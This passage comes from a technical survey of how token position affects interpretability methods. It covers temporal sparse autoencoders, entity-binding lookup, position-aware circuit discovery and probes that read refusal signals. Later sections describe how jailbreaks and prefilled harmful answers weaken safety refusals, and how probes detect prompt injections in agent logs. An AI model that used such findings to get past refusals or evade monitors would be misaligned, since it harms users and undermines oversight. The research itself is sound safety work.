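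The dimension result also doesn't by itself establish that later activations need more latents. In the example with k perpendicular directions, each activation lies along a single direction, so one latent is enough to describe it however large k is. The measured rise in dimension shows that texts differ in more ways at later positions. This could be because each activation contains more concepts, as Lubana and colleagues believe, or because the subjects of the texts are more varied by then. Counting how many latents an SAE needs at each position to reach the same accuracy would test the claim more directly.

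### From a fixed budget to different latents for similar activations

Lubana and colleagues prove in four steps that if later activations outgrow the budget, an SAE must start to describe similar activations with different latents.

1. Suppose that activations lie on a smooth surface, and that from a given activation x one can move along the surface in m independent directions.
2. While the same K latents stay active, every reconstruction is a combination of the same K vectors plus a constant, so the reconstructions fill at most K dimensions.
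3. If K is smaller than m, these reconstructions can't cover even a small patch of the surface around x, and some activations near x will have large errors.
4. An SAE with low error everywhere must therefore switch to a different set of latents somewhere within that patch.

The simplest case has a budget of one latent and activations that vary in two directions. Suppose latent A points along (0.6, 0.8) and latent B along (0.8, 0.6). The activation (3, 4) is 5 times A's direction, and (4, 3) is 5 times B's. Between them, the SAE uses whichever latent fits better, switching where the two entries are equal. So (3.49, 3.51) activates only A and (3.51, 3.49) activates only B. These two activations are practically identical, but the SAE's output doesn't show it. With a budget of two, both latents could be active and their strengths would change gradually.

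If the budget stays the same while the number of directions grows, other latents that carry the same information may replace the one for a topic, and to someone tracking that topic through a long document, it will seem to have ended. However, the theorem assumes very low error. Real SAEs leave a noticeable part of each activation unexplained, so a tight budget can make them less accurate instead. Lubana and colleagues support the argument with stories in which SAE latents grouped tokens by word rather than by event. They did not measure whether latents switch more often further into a text.

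### Splitting activations into old and new information

Lubana and colleagues propose a remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

1. It converts the current and earlier activations into lists of latent activations, using one shared dictionary.
2. A small attention layer compares the current token with the earlier ones and forms a weighted average of their lists. This average is the predictable code.
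3. It subtracts the reconstruction that the predictable code gives from the activation.
4. An ordinary SAE describes what is left. This is the novel code.

Only the novel code has to be sparse, so the assumption that tokens are independent now applies only to the new information. Reconstruction was about as good as with standard SAEs. On web text, for example, the normalised error was 0.139, the same as for a BatchTopK SAE.

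The two codes captured different information. The researchers separated a story's activations into slowly and rapidly changing parts and measured how similar each code was to each part, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 on the slow part, while standard SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37. Predictable codes were also similar for tokens within the same event and different for tokens in different events.

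In the longest test, the model read random walks of 500 tokens over a three-by-three grid, where each square had an arbitrary word such as "apple" or "car". Neighbouring words in the text were always neighbours on the grid, and the model had to infer the layout from this alone. The predictable code reproduced the grid, while standard SAEs recovered it only partly. Replacing the code for the last token made the model continue as if the walk were on another square, but this worked for only four of the nine squares, and for none with standard SAEs.

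The other tests used shorter texts: stories that generally had fewer than 150 tokens, and the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 chats. In the chats, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's, but they also changed gradually from early to late positions. A detector that reads these codes may therefore need a separate check for position. Attention in the method's own layer could also become diluted on very long texts, as it does in the model's heads.

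### Latents that stay steady between neighbouring tokens

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective instead of the SAE itself. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level information, such as the text's topic, and the other 80% for details such as grammar. The high-level latents are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own, and the rest fill in what is missing.

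A further loss term, known as a contrastive loss, keeps the high-level latents steady. Let z(t) be their activations at one token and s the cosine similarity. For each text in a batch, the term is mainly

−log( e^s(z(t), z(t−1)) / sum over texts j of e^s(z(t), z_j(t−1)) )

where z_j(t−1) comes from text j. The loss falls when a token's high-level latents resemble those of the token before it, and rises when they resemble those in other texts. Without the second part, the latents could satisfy the objective by never changing at all.

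In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE. Small probes on its latents were clearly better than probes on standard SAEs at identifying the subject of an exam question, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. The researchers also joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The active high-level latents changed clearly at the joins, though some continued to fire in the next, unrelated piece. The researchers suggest that the model itself may still retain the earlier context there.

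The objective compares only neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't directly require a latent to stay on for a whole page. Bhalla and colleagues tried comparing each token with a random one fewer than 25 tokens earlier, which still covers only a few sentences. This made probes 11 percentage points better at telling which question a token came from, but 10 points worse at grammar. They don't state how many tokens their joined texts contain or give a maximum length for their tests.

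Latents that describe whole passages can reflect length as well as meaning. The researchers used theirs to study a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two chatbot answers. They averaged each latent over each answer and looked for latents that were stronger in the rejected answers. Some were about crime or violence, as expected. Others had labels such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", and differences in these latents correlated with differences in length. Rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. Longer answers may use more formal language, or these latents may become stronger later in any answer. Plotting the latents against position would help distinguish these explanations.

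### A different memory span for each latent

Both methods fix in advance which part of the code should change slowly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead train SAEs with a learned timescale for each latent. They first found that, in ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, activations stay aligned with a latent's direction for some time after it fires. The alignment faded faster in texts made of sentences from unrelated documents, so it depends partly on the text staying on one subject. How long it lasted varied widely between latents.

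A Persistent SAE gives each latent a running state h, which it updates at every token with the latent's new activation a:

h(t) = λ × h(t−1) + (1 − λ) × a(t)

The Persistent SAE reconstructs the residual stream from its latents' states rather than from their new activations. Each latent has its own λ, which training sets between 0 and 0.999. Training raises a latent's λ if carrying its state forward helps reconstruct later tokens. Most latents ended up with short timescales and a few with long ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the Persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE from the same study.

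Luo and colleagues tried the method on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. They ran records of agents' work through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted material, and applied the same probe to tokens up to 350 positions later. They used only failed attacks, so the probe couldn't rely on the agent doing something malicious. At the end of the untrusted material, the fast latents and the standard SAEs detected injections best, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the distance grew. The slowest 1% of latents kept a clearer signal. When the researchers asked the model whether an injection had occurred, pushing its activations along directions built from these slow latents also had the largest effect on its answer.

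Training used sequences of 256 tokens, with every state starting at zero, which creates a new dependence on length. If a latent fires once and then stays off, its state n tokens later is λⁿ times what it was. If it fires equally strongly on every token, its state rises towards that strength and reaches a fraction 1 − λⁿ of it after n tokens.

| λ | Tokens until a single activation halves | Share left after 350 tokens | Level under constant firing, after 256 tokens | Level under constant firing, after 2,000 tokens |
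|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 3% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 70% | 23% | 86% |

A latent with λ near 0.999 reaches at most 23% of its full level during training. In a 2,000-token document on a single subject, it could reach nearly four times that level, so the SAE would add far more of the latent's direction to the reconstruction than it did in training. A probe with a fixed threshold on this latent could then raise false alarms just because the text is long. Latents with λ of 0.99 or less would hardly be affected, because they come close to their full level within 256 tokens.

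The limit on λ also restricts how long a single activation can affect a latent. After 10,000 tokens, even the slowest possible latent retains less than 0.01% of that activation. Luo and colleagues think the signal in their injection test lasted partly because the same latents fired again on later tokens. In a long agent session, the signal would depend almost entirely on this repeated firing, so it would last only if the monitored model still represented the injection thousands of tokens later.

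## Looking up who has what: a mechanism that changes as lists grow

A model that wraps lines counts characters, restarting at every newline. It can also track its position in a list, by item rather than by character. Suppose the input is "Ann has the book, Joe has the lamp, Tim has the map. Who has the book?" To answer "Ann", the model has to link each person to an object while reading, which researchers call binding, and then find the right link. Studies of short lists suggested a simple account of this lookup, but that account often fails for longer lists, and how badly it fails depends on which item the question is about.

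### The positional account

According to the positional account, the model first finds which pair contains the book, here pair 1, and then fetches the person in that pair. Between the two steps, it only needs to carry the number 1. This number counts pairs rather than tokens, so it differs from all four senses of position defined earlier.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters two sentences, such as one placing Alice in the capital of France and one placing Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model tags each pair by adding one vector to the name and another to the country. Both vectors depend on the pair's place in the list rather than on the words in the pair. They estimated the difference between the two countries' tags and used it to swap them. Accuracy fell from at least 99%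 to at most 3%, as expected if the model now matched each person with the other's country. When they also swapped the names' tags, accuracy returned to at least 97%. They also altered the rotary positions so that the two names appeared to have traded places, and the answers hardly changed, so the tag doesn't depend on the token's index.

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) measured how the vector at the last token changes when the question switches from one fact in a list to another, averaged this change over many lists, and added it to a question about a new list with different names. In lists of four facts, this made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact 84% of the time, compared with 54% for Gemma 3 4B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. The index corresponds to the position of the fact rather than the name. After "Alice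 and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", a question about Carol nearly always produced a vector typical of the second fact, although hers is the third name.

### Two other ways to find the answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested the positional account against two alternatives on lists of up to 20 groups, most of which had three items instead of two. They wrote each mechanism as a small causal model with a single variable, which stands for what the last token of the question carries just before the language model retrieves the answer.

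- In the *positional* mechanism, the variable is the index of the group. The model outputs the person at that index.
- In the *lexical* mechanism, it is the word from the question, "book". The model outputs the person in the group that contains this word.
- In the *reflexive* mechanism, it is a pointer to the answer, Ann. The model outputs "Ann" if she is in the text.

The causal mask explains why a model would need the reflexive mechanism. In "Ann has the book", the token "Ann" comes first, so its vector can't contain anything about the book, and a later search for "book" won't locate it. The token "book" comes after "Ann", so it can store a pointer back to "Ann" before any question is asked. When a question mentions the book, the second "book" token copies the pointer from the first, and the last token uses it to retrieve "Ann". If the question is "What does Ann have?", the answer comes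 second in its pair, so its vector can include Ann's name and the lexical mechanism works.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route in Gemma 2 2B by blocking attention between chosen tokens. For questions whose answer comes first, accuracy fell to 6% when they blocked the question's key word from attending to the same word in the list and to the token after it in layers 8 to 12. For questions that can use the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked the key word's attention to every list item in all layers.

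### One swap worked by hand

To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two texts. They copied the last token's residual-stream vector from the second run into the first, at the last layer before retrieval, and let the first run continue. Here is a version with three pairs:

- First text: "Ann has the book, Joe has the lamp, Tim has the map. Who has the book?"
- Second text: "Joe has the map, Tim has the book, Ann has the lamp. Who has the book?"

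Without the swap, the answer is Ann for the first text and Tim for the second. After the swap, each mechanism would produce a different answer for the first text.

| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Pair 2, where the book is in the second text | Joe |
| Lexical | The word "book" | Ann |
| Reflexive | A pointer to Tim, who has the book in the second text | Tim |

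If the model answers "Joe", it used the index. The answer "Ann" is ambiguous, because the model would also give it if the swap did nothing. Every three-pair list has this problem, since three different predictions cover all three names and one of them must match the original answer. Adding a fourth pair, "Kim has the cup", to the end of both lists solves this if the question in the first text is changed to who has the cup. A swap that does nothing then gives "Kim", and the other three predictions stay the same.

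The answer "Tim" is ambiguous too. It is also the answer to the second text, so the copied vector might contain the name rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer did not appear in the first. The model did not give the missing answer, which suggests that the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to in the first text. When they copied the vector one layer later, after the model had retrieved the name, it did give that answer, so it could output a name absent from the first text.

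### What happens in longer lists

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and tested two on all ten tasks in the study. The results were similar throughout, including when the researchers varied the wording of each item.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers after a swap. Many of the other answers followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism, and the rest came mostly from groups close to where the positional mechanism pointed. The reflexive mechanism mattered more than the lexical one when the answer came first in its group, as in "Who has the book?", and less when the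 answer came last.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried every list length from 3 to 20 groups in two models. The positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end of lists of every length, but became less effective in the middle as lists got longer. Longer lists are also longer texts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences to match the token count of a 20-group list. The padding changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens, at least in that range.

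They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_P × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L × [i = i_L] + w_R × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on where i_P is in the list. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the group.

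The curve's width strongly affects how reliably the model picks the right group. For illustration, a curve with a σ of 0.5 has a height of 0.80 at its centre and 0.11 one group away, so the right group stands out. With a σ of 3, also an invented value, the heights are 0.133 and 0.126, and a little noise is enough to make the model choose a neighbour. The fitted curves were narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower towards the end.

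The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's average answers on the musicians task, then compared it with simpler versions on held-out combinations of groups. A score of 1 means the predicted probabilities match the model's exactly.

| Version | Answer comes first in its group | Answer comes last |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.67 |
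| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| An exact index and nothing else | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The fifth row is the positional account in its original form. It does slightly worse than assuming every group is equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to one group, which is often the wrong one. The mix varies by model. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the reflexive term for answers that come first only lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.86, so this model seems to rely more on the index.

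The swaps force the mechanisms to disagree, whereas in ordinary text they all point to the same person, so these figures are not error rates. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with whichever of the other two was stronger, the model consistently gave the answer they shared, so a vague index does little harm as long as another mechanism still works.

Long texts may weaken that backup. The researchers inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, about 10,000 in total. In Gemma 2 2B, the lexical mechanism lost influence as the filler increased. With the most filler, almost no information about the index remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. But 10,000 tokens exceeds Gemma 2's context length of 8,192, which may account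 for some of the decline.

Zhou's measurements suggest a reason for the vagueness in the middle of lists. In lists of up to eight facts, each position has its own vector, and neighbouring vectors are closer together further down the list. Steering towards a fact worked best when its vector was far from its nearest neighbour, and this distance explained 82% of the variance in success within models. The first fact was the easiest to steer towards. The direction from the first fact's vector to a later fact's vector hardly changed when Zhou removed the facts that followed the later one. Extending a list therefore seems to leave the existing vectors roughly where they were and add new ones close to them.

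Zhou tested short lists and concludes that models look up facts by order of mention rather than by name, which resembles the positional account. But order of mention explained only 29% to 66% of the variation in the vectors between questions, depending on the model, and Zhou accepts that models draw on the other two mechanisms when lists are long.

### What two or three pairs hide

In short lists, models look up facts almost entirely by index, and changing the index is usually enough to change the answer. A researcher who tested only two or three pairs would conclude that this holds for lists of any length, and more tests of the same kind would only confirm it. A tool based on that conclusion might read the index from the last token to identify which entry a model is using. It would work on lists of three entries but often return a neighbouring entry for the tenth of twenty.

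Two-pair lists have no middle, and they make interventions look more precise than they are. If an intervention pushes the model off the right answer, only one other answer in the list remains, so even a crude disturbance can look like a clean switch to the other pair. Zhou used four facts for this reason. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, earlier studies of two or three groups also asked only about the last item in each group, where the reflexive mechanism plays little part. Two other studies used seven groups and found that the positional account predicted the models' behaviour poorly, an early sign of the problem.

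*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still uses the two-pair design, testing for pair tags by replacing one tag with the other. This can show that a tag exists, but not how much a model would rely on it in a list of twenty pairs.

Many models also can't recall longer lists. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can hold before its recall falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Across 29 open models, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test allowed. It was 4 for Pythia-12B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers using 20 pairs should therefore first check that the model usually answers correctly, or they may end up describing how the lookup fails.

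### Circuits with one score per connection

Even with long lists, a method that adds up its results over all positions can miss a change of mechanism. Automatic circuit discovery usually does this. A circuit is a small set of components (attention heads and feed-forward parts) and connections between them that is enough to perform a task. To find one, researchers run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted prompt that changes the answer. A common method, edge attribution patching, then estimates how much the result would change if one connection carried its value from the corrupted run:

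score ≈ (z* − z) · g

Here z and z* are the sending component's outputs in the normal and corrupted runs. The vector g is the gradient of the result with respect to the receiving component's input. The result is typically the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. The method calculates a score at every position and adds up the scores, so each connection gets a single number.

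Suppose connection A has a score of +10 at the word "book" in the question and −9 at the last token, while connection B has a score of 0.5 at each of 12 positions. When the scores are summed, A's mostly cancel, leaving a total of 1, while B's many small scores add up to an exaggerated total of 6. B therefore ranks higher, although A has a far stronger effect at the two positions where it acts.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects, cancellation and exaggerated totals, in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The researchers ranked the model's connections with and without cancellation and compared the top 1% of each ranking. The two sets differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when the same method was applied to different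 samples of prompts. A similar comparison for exaggerated totals gave 17.5% and 3.6%.

### Scoring each position separately

The remedy is to treat the same component at different positions as separate parts of the circuit. Within a position, the formula stays the same. Between positions, information can travel only through attention, so an earlier token s can affect a later token t through the key and value at s and the query at t. The method replaces one of these three with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output at t, and multiplies the change by the gradient. Replacing the value changes what the head copies, while replacing the key or query changes where it attends. The method then builds the circuit backwards from the output at the last token. At each step, it adds the connection into the existing circuit that has the largest absolute score.

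Combining scores from many prompts requires knowing which positions correspond. The subject of the same kind of sentence can be "War", which is one token, or "Black Plague", which is more than one, so Haklay and colleagues use a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt.

1. They score every connection between tokens in each prompt.
2. They add up the scores that link the same two spans and average the sums over the prompts.
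3. They choose a circuit made of connections between spans.
4. To test it, they translate it back into the tokens of each prompt and disable all other connections.

A language model can write the schema. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got better results when they marked the tokens that most affected the model being studied. For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the marks led Claude to split the first year into two pairs of digits, as a human expert had. Without them, it put all four digits in one span, and small circuits were less faithful.

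Faithfulness here is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction matches the full model's. On the task with years, position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Among highly faithful circuits, the position-aware ones were also much smaller on the task with names, in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama. Circuits from Claude's marked schemas did about as well as those from human schemas. Some of the size difference is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include each connection at every position, even where it does nothing.

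Schemas don't remove the problem entirely, because scores within a span are still added together and can cancel out if the span is too broad. The order of spans is also fixed, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse sentences that begin with the repeated name separately from those that begin with the other name. Lists of 3 and 20 pairs could share a schema only if one span covered all the middle pairs, which would hide differences among those pairs. It would be safer to find a circuit for each list length and compare the circuits.

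Prompts of equal length remain common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), whose tasks include binding, keeps every corrupted prompt the same length as the normal one so that their positions line up.

### How much cancels on a copying task

The damage from ignoring position can be modest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies how five Pythia models copy common and rare words. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. A corrupted version of each prompt replaces the last five words with others. The paper's main question is whether circuits for common and rare words work differently, but it also recalculates its attribution scores position by position.

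Summing over positions cancelled between 7% and 13% of the total absolute attribution. Between 64% and 74% of the total was at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The first 17 of the 22 positions had none, because the two prompts are identical up to that point and the causal mask keeps later differences from affecting earlier positions.

This concentration limits how much can cancel. If 64% of the attribution is at one position and the other 36% all has the opposite sign, 28% of the total remains. If 74% is at one position, at least 48% remains. The measured remainder was 87% to 93%, so most scores at the other positions were small or had the same sign as the score at the last token. For this task, a single score per connection mostly reflects what the connection does at the last token.

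A few connections could still have large errors that the overall percentage doesn't show. That percentage also isn't directly comparable with Haklay and colleagues' 17.1%, which measures changes in a ranking rather than lost attribution. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave position-aware discovery on their task to future work.

Other tasks may spread attribution more widely. In Haklay and colleagues' task with names, the corrupted prompt changes the names at three places, starting near the beginning of the sentence. In the lookup task, two lists with different pairings can differ from the first pair to the last. The blocking experiments in Gemma also show that the reflexive pointer passes from the list to the question's key word and then to the last token, so a connection could help at one place and hurt at another. These effects would partly cancel when scores are summed across positions. An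 easy way to check how much is lost is to divide the size of each connection's summed score by the sum of the sizes of its scores at each position. For lookup, this check would have to be repeated for lists of different lengths and for questions about different places in the list, because a low figure on a list of three pairs is weak evidence about the middle of a list of twenty.

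## Refusal signals that sit at particular tokens

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal usually begins with the first words of the answer. Researchers can try to tell from a model's activations whether it represents a request as harmful, or whether it is about to refuse. How accurately they can tell either one depends on which position in the chat format they read the activations from.

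### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) defined the problem of shallow safety alignment. It compares safety-trained models with versions that lack this training, and finds that the two differ mainly in the probabilities they give to the first few answer tokens. The measure is the KL divergence at each position,

D = sum over tokens v of p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

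where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities of token v in the trained and the untrained model. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". If the trained model gives them 0.95 and 0.05 and the untrained one 0.10 and 0.90, D is about 2. If the two models give 0.60 and 0.40 against 0.55 and 0.45 at the thirtieth token, D is about 0.005.

The paper also finds that an untrained model becomes about as safe as a trained one if it starts its answers with a stock refusal phrase, because text that begins with a refusal tends to continue as one. A trained model loses most of its protection when something makes it start its answers another way.

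Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found that when Llama 2 refused a set of 50 harmful requests, every refusal began with "I" and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". They give three reasons: the people who write training examples put the refusal first, training penalises large departures from the original model, and early tokens strongly influence the rest of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on the third reason to explain why training settles on shallow solutions.

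Researchers later looked for the same concentration inside the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists studies that traced safety behaviour to 50 attention heads in Llama models, or to as few as 5% of neurons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such results concern particular model families and attacks, and don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

Common training methods make a model decide whether to refuse at the first answer token, but a model can learn to decide elsewhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the conversation, then a decision token, then its reply. The difference between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded.

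### Recognising harm and being about to refuse

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the harmfulness and refusal signals are strongest at different tokens. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens after the instruction. At each of these tokens, they computed one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell into.

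| Request and outcome | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Harmful | Answered |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless | Refused |

The first place mostly reflects what the request is, and the second what the model will do. Zhao and colleagues support this reading with a steering test in which they added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Steering along the direction found at the instruction token changed the model's answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though it makes a model refuse harmless requests.

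The distinction is useful in practice. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, a detector based on the model's own harm signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta.

Whether a model refuses seems to depend heavily on its activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the answer. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on harmful requests and replaced some activations with those from harmless requests. The models were much more likely to comply when the activations were replaced in the template region than when they were replaced in the instruction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also places refusal in a narrow set of control tokens, but reports that the information used there varies by model family.

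Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the answer in *HARC*. They computed a harm direction and a refusal direction from the average activation over the first 32 answer tokens, and compared them with the directions from the prompt. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the two harm directions were similar, as were the two refusal directions, while harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis, so a probe there could hardly distinguish the two concepts at any token.

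They also examined jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Of three methods, one weakened only the refusal signal in the prompt, one weakened only the harm signal, and one weakened both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, the harm signal returned, though less strongly for the method that had weakened both. With the method that weakened only the harm signal, the refusal signal was active before the answer, yet the model still complied, so a high refusal score at the right token doesn't guarantee a refusal.

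Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together in both the prompt and the answer. This reduced the average success rate of attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5 7B.

### The assistant header deep inside an answer

If template tokens gather the evidence for a refusal, they might also do so in the middle of an answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment*, starting from conversations in which a harmful answer was already under way. On a standard set of harmful requests, 25 tokens of such an answer reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%.

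At intervals they copied the conversation, inserted the assistant header into the copy and read the activation at one header token, in most models the word "assistant" or its equivalent. They then discarded the copy so the check didn't affect the answer. The header's position index and the context length differ at every check, but its format position stays the same.

They trained probes on 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful conversations. They cut each answer to 500 tokens and took an activation every 25 tokens, giving 600,000 training examples. They tested models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. Probes on the inserted header reached more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations, where always answering "benign" would score 67%. Probes on the last generated token were considerably less accurate in every family. An inserted line break worked less well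 than any header token.

The difference grew as the answer went on. In a two-dimensional map of activations from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and benign conversations overlapped just before the answer began. Further into the answer, the header's activations separated into two groups, while those of the last generated token became more mixed. This is probably because a mid-sentence token's activations mainly help predict the next word, whereas safety training has repeatedly taught the model to choose between answering and refusing at the header.

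Zhang and colleagues used the header in two ways. Either they let the model write up to 20 tokens after it and stopped the answer if a refusal appeared, or they applied the probe directly. Gemma 2 9B, 500 tokens into harmful answers to requests from four test sets, gave these results:

| Method | Refusal rate across the four sets |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0% to 1.3% |
| Fine-tuning the model to refuse in mid-answer | 47% to 61% |
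| Inserting the header and letting the model continue | 79% to 94% |
| Inserting the header and applying the probe | 99.7% to 100% |

The probes were trained on only the first 500 tokens of answers, but they detected close to 100% of harmful answers at 2,500 tokens on all the open models tested. This is one of the clearest cases of a detector that carries over to longer texts. It probably works because the format position stays fixed while the text before it grows.

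The harmful answers all came from a single GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to comply, while the benign ones came from other collections. The probe may therefore have partly learned that model's style, and the tests at 2,500 tokens used answers from the same source. Style is probably not the whole explanation, because it should have helped the probes on the last generated token just as much. Also, when Gemma 2 9B wrote its own harmful answers in response to jailbreaks, the header probe cut the attackers' success rate from over 50% to 2%.

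### The end of the reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which adds format positions at the start, body and end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal probe's output across all of these positions.

Yin and colleagues trained the probe on the last-layer activation at the final token of each training text. Texts labelled as refusals came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the others came from a set of ordinary conversations. With 256 examples, the probe reached over 95% accuracy on held-out texts. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and used the term "refusal score" for the probability it produced.

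In models that often comply with harmful requests, including versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the score rose gradually during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-behaved models of the same family. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which form the fixed template that closes the reasoning. In Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse more reliably, the score fell little or not at all, and in such models it sometimes rose at the end. The drop was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the drop shrank and refusals became more common.

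Yin and colleagues interpret this as a model that intends to refuse and then changes course at the last moment. But the probe may have been detecting harm as well as refusal, because in its training texts every refusal answered a harmful request and every normal answer a harmless one. Suppose harm and refusal have perpendicular directions, and the probe adds their strengths and classifies any total above 1 as a refusal. In the middle of the reasoning, where the text discusses the danger of the request, a model that will go on to comply might have a harm strength of 1.5 and a refusal strength of 0, which the probe would classify as a refusal. At the closing template, where the model is preparing its answer, the harm strength might be only 0.2, so the score would collapse even though the refusal strength had stayed at 0.

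However, the drop isn't only an artefact of the probe. Yin and colleagues applied the probe separately to each attention head's output at the closing template and found a few heads that pushed the score down. Switching off 3% of heads, selected in this way, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. So something at the end of the reasoning influences the outcome, either by suppressing an intention to refuse or by preventing the model from forming one after it recognises harm.

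Because switching off heads can damage other abilities, they also tried fine-tuning the models to repair them. For each of 40,000 safety examples, they subtracted the final score from the plateau score, then trained on only the 700 examples with the largest drop. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

| Training examples | Direct requests, Llama 8B | Direct requests, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B |
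|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 selected by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the small set gives most of the benefit and lowers scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 points for the full set. But the comparison doesn't include 700 examples picked at random, so it doesn't show how much of the small set's benefit comes from choosing examples by their drop.

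### The start of the reasoning

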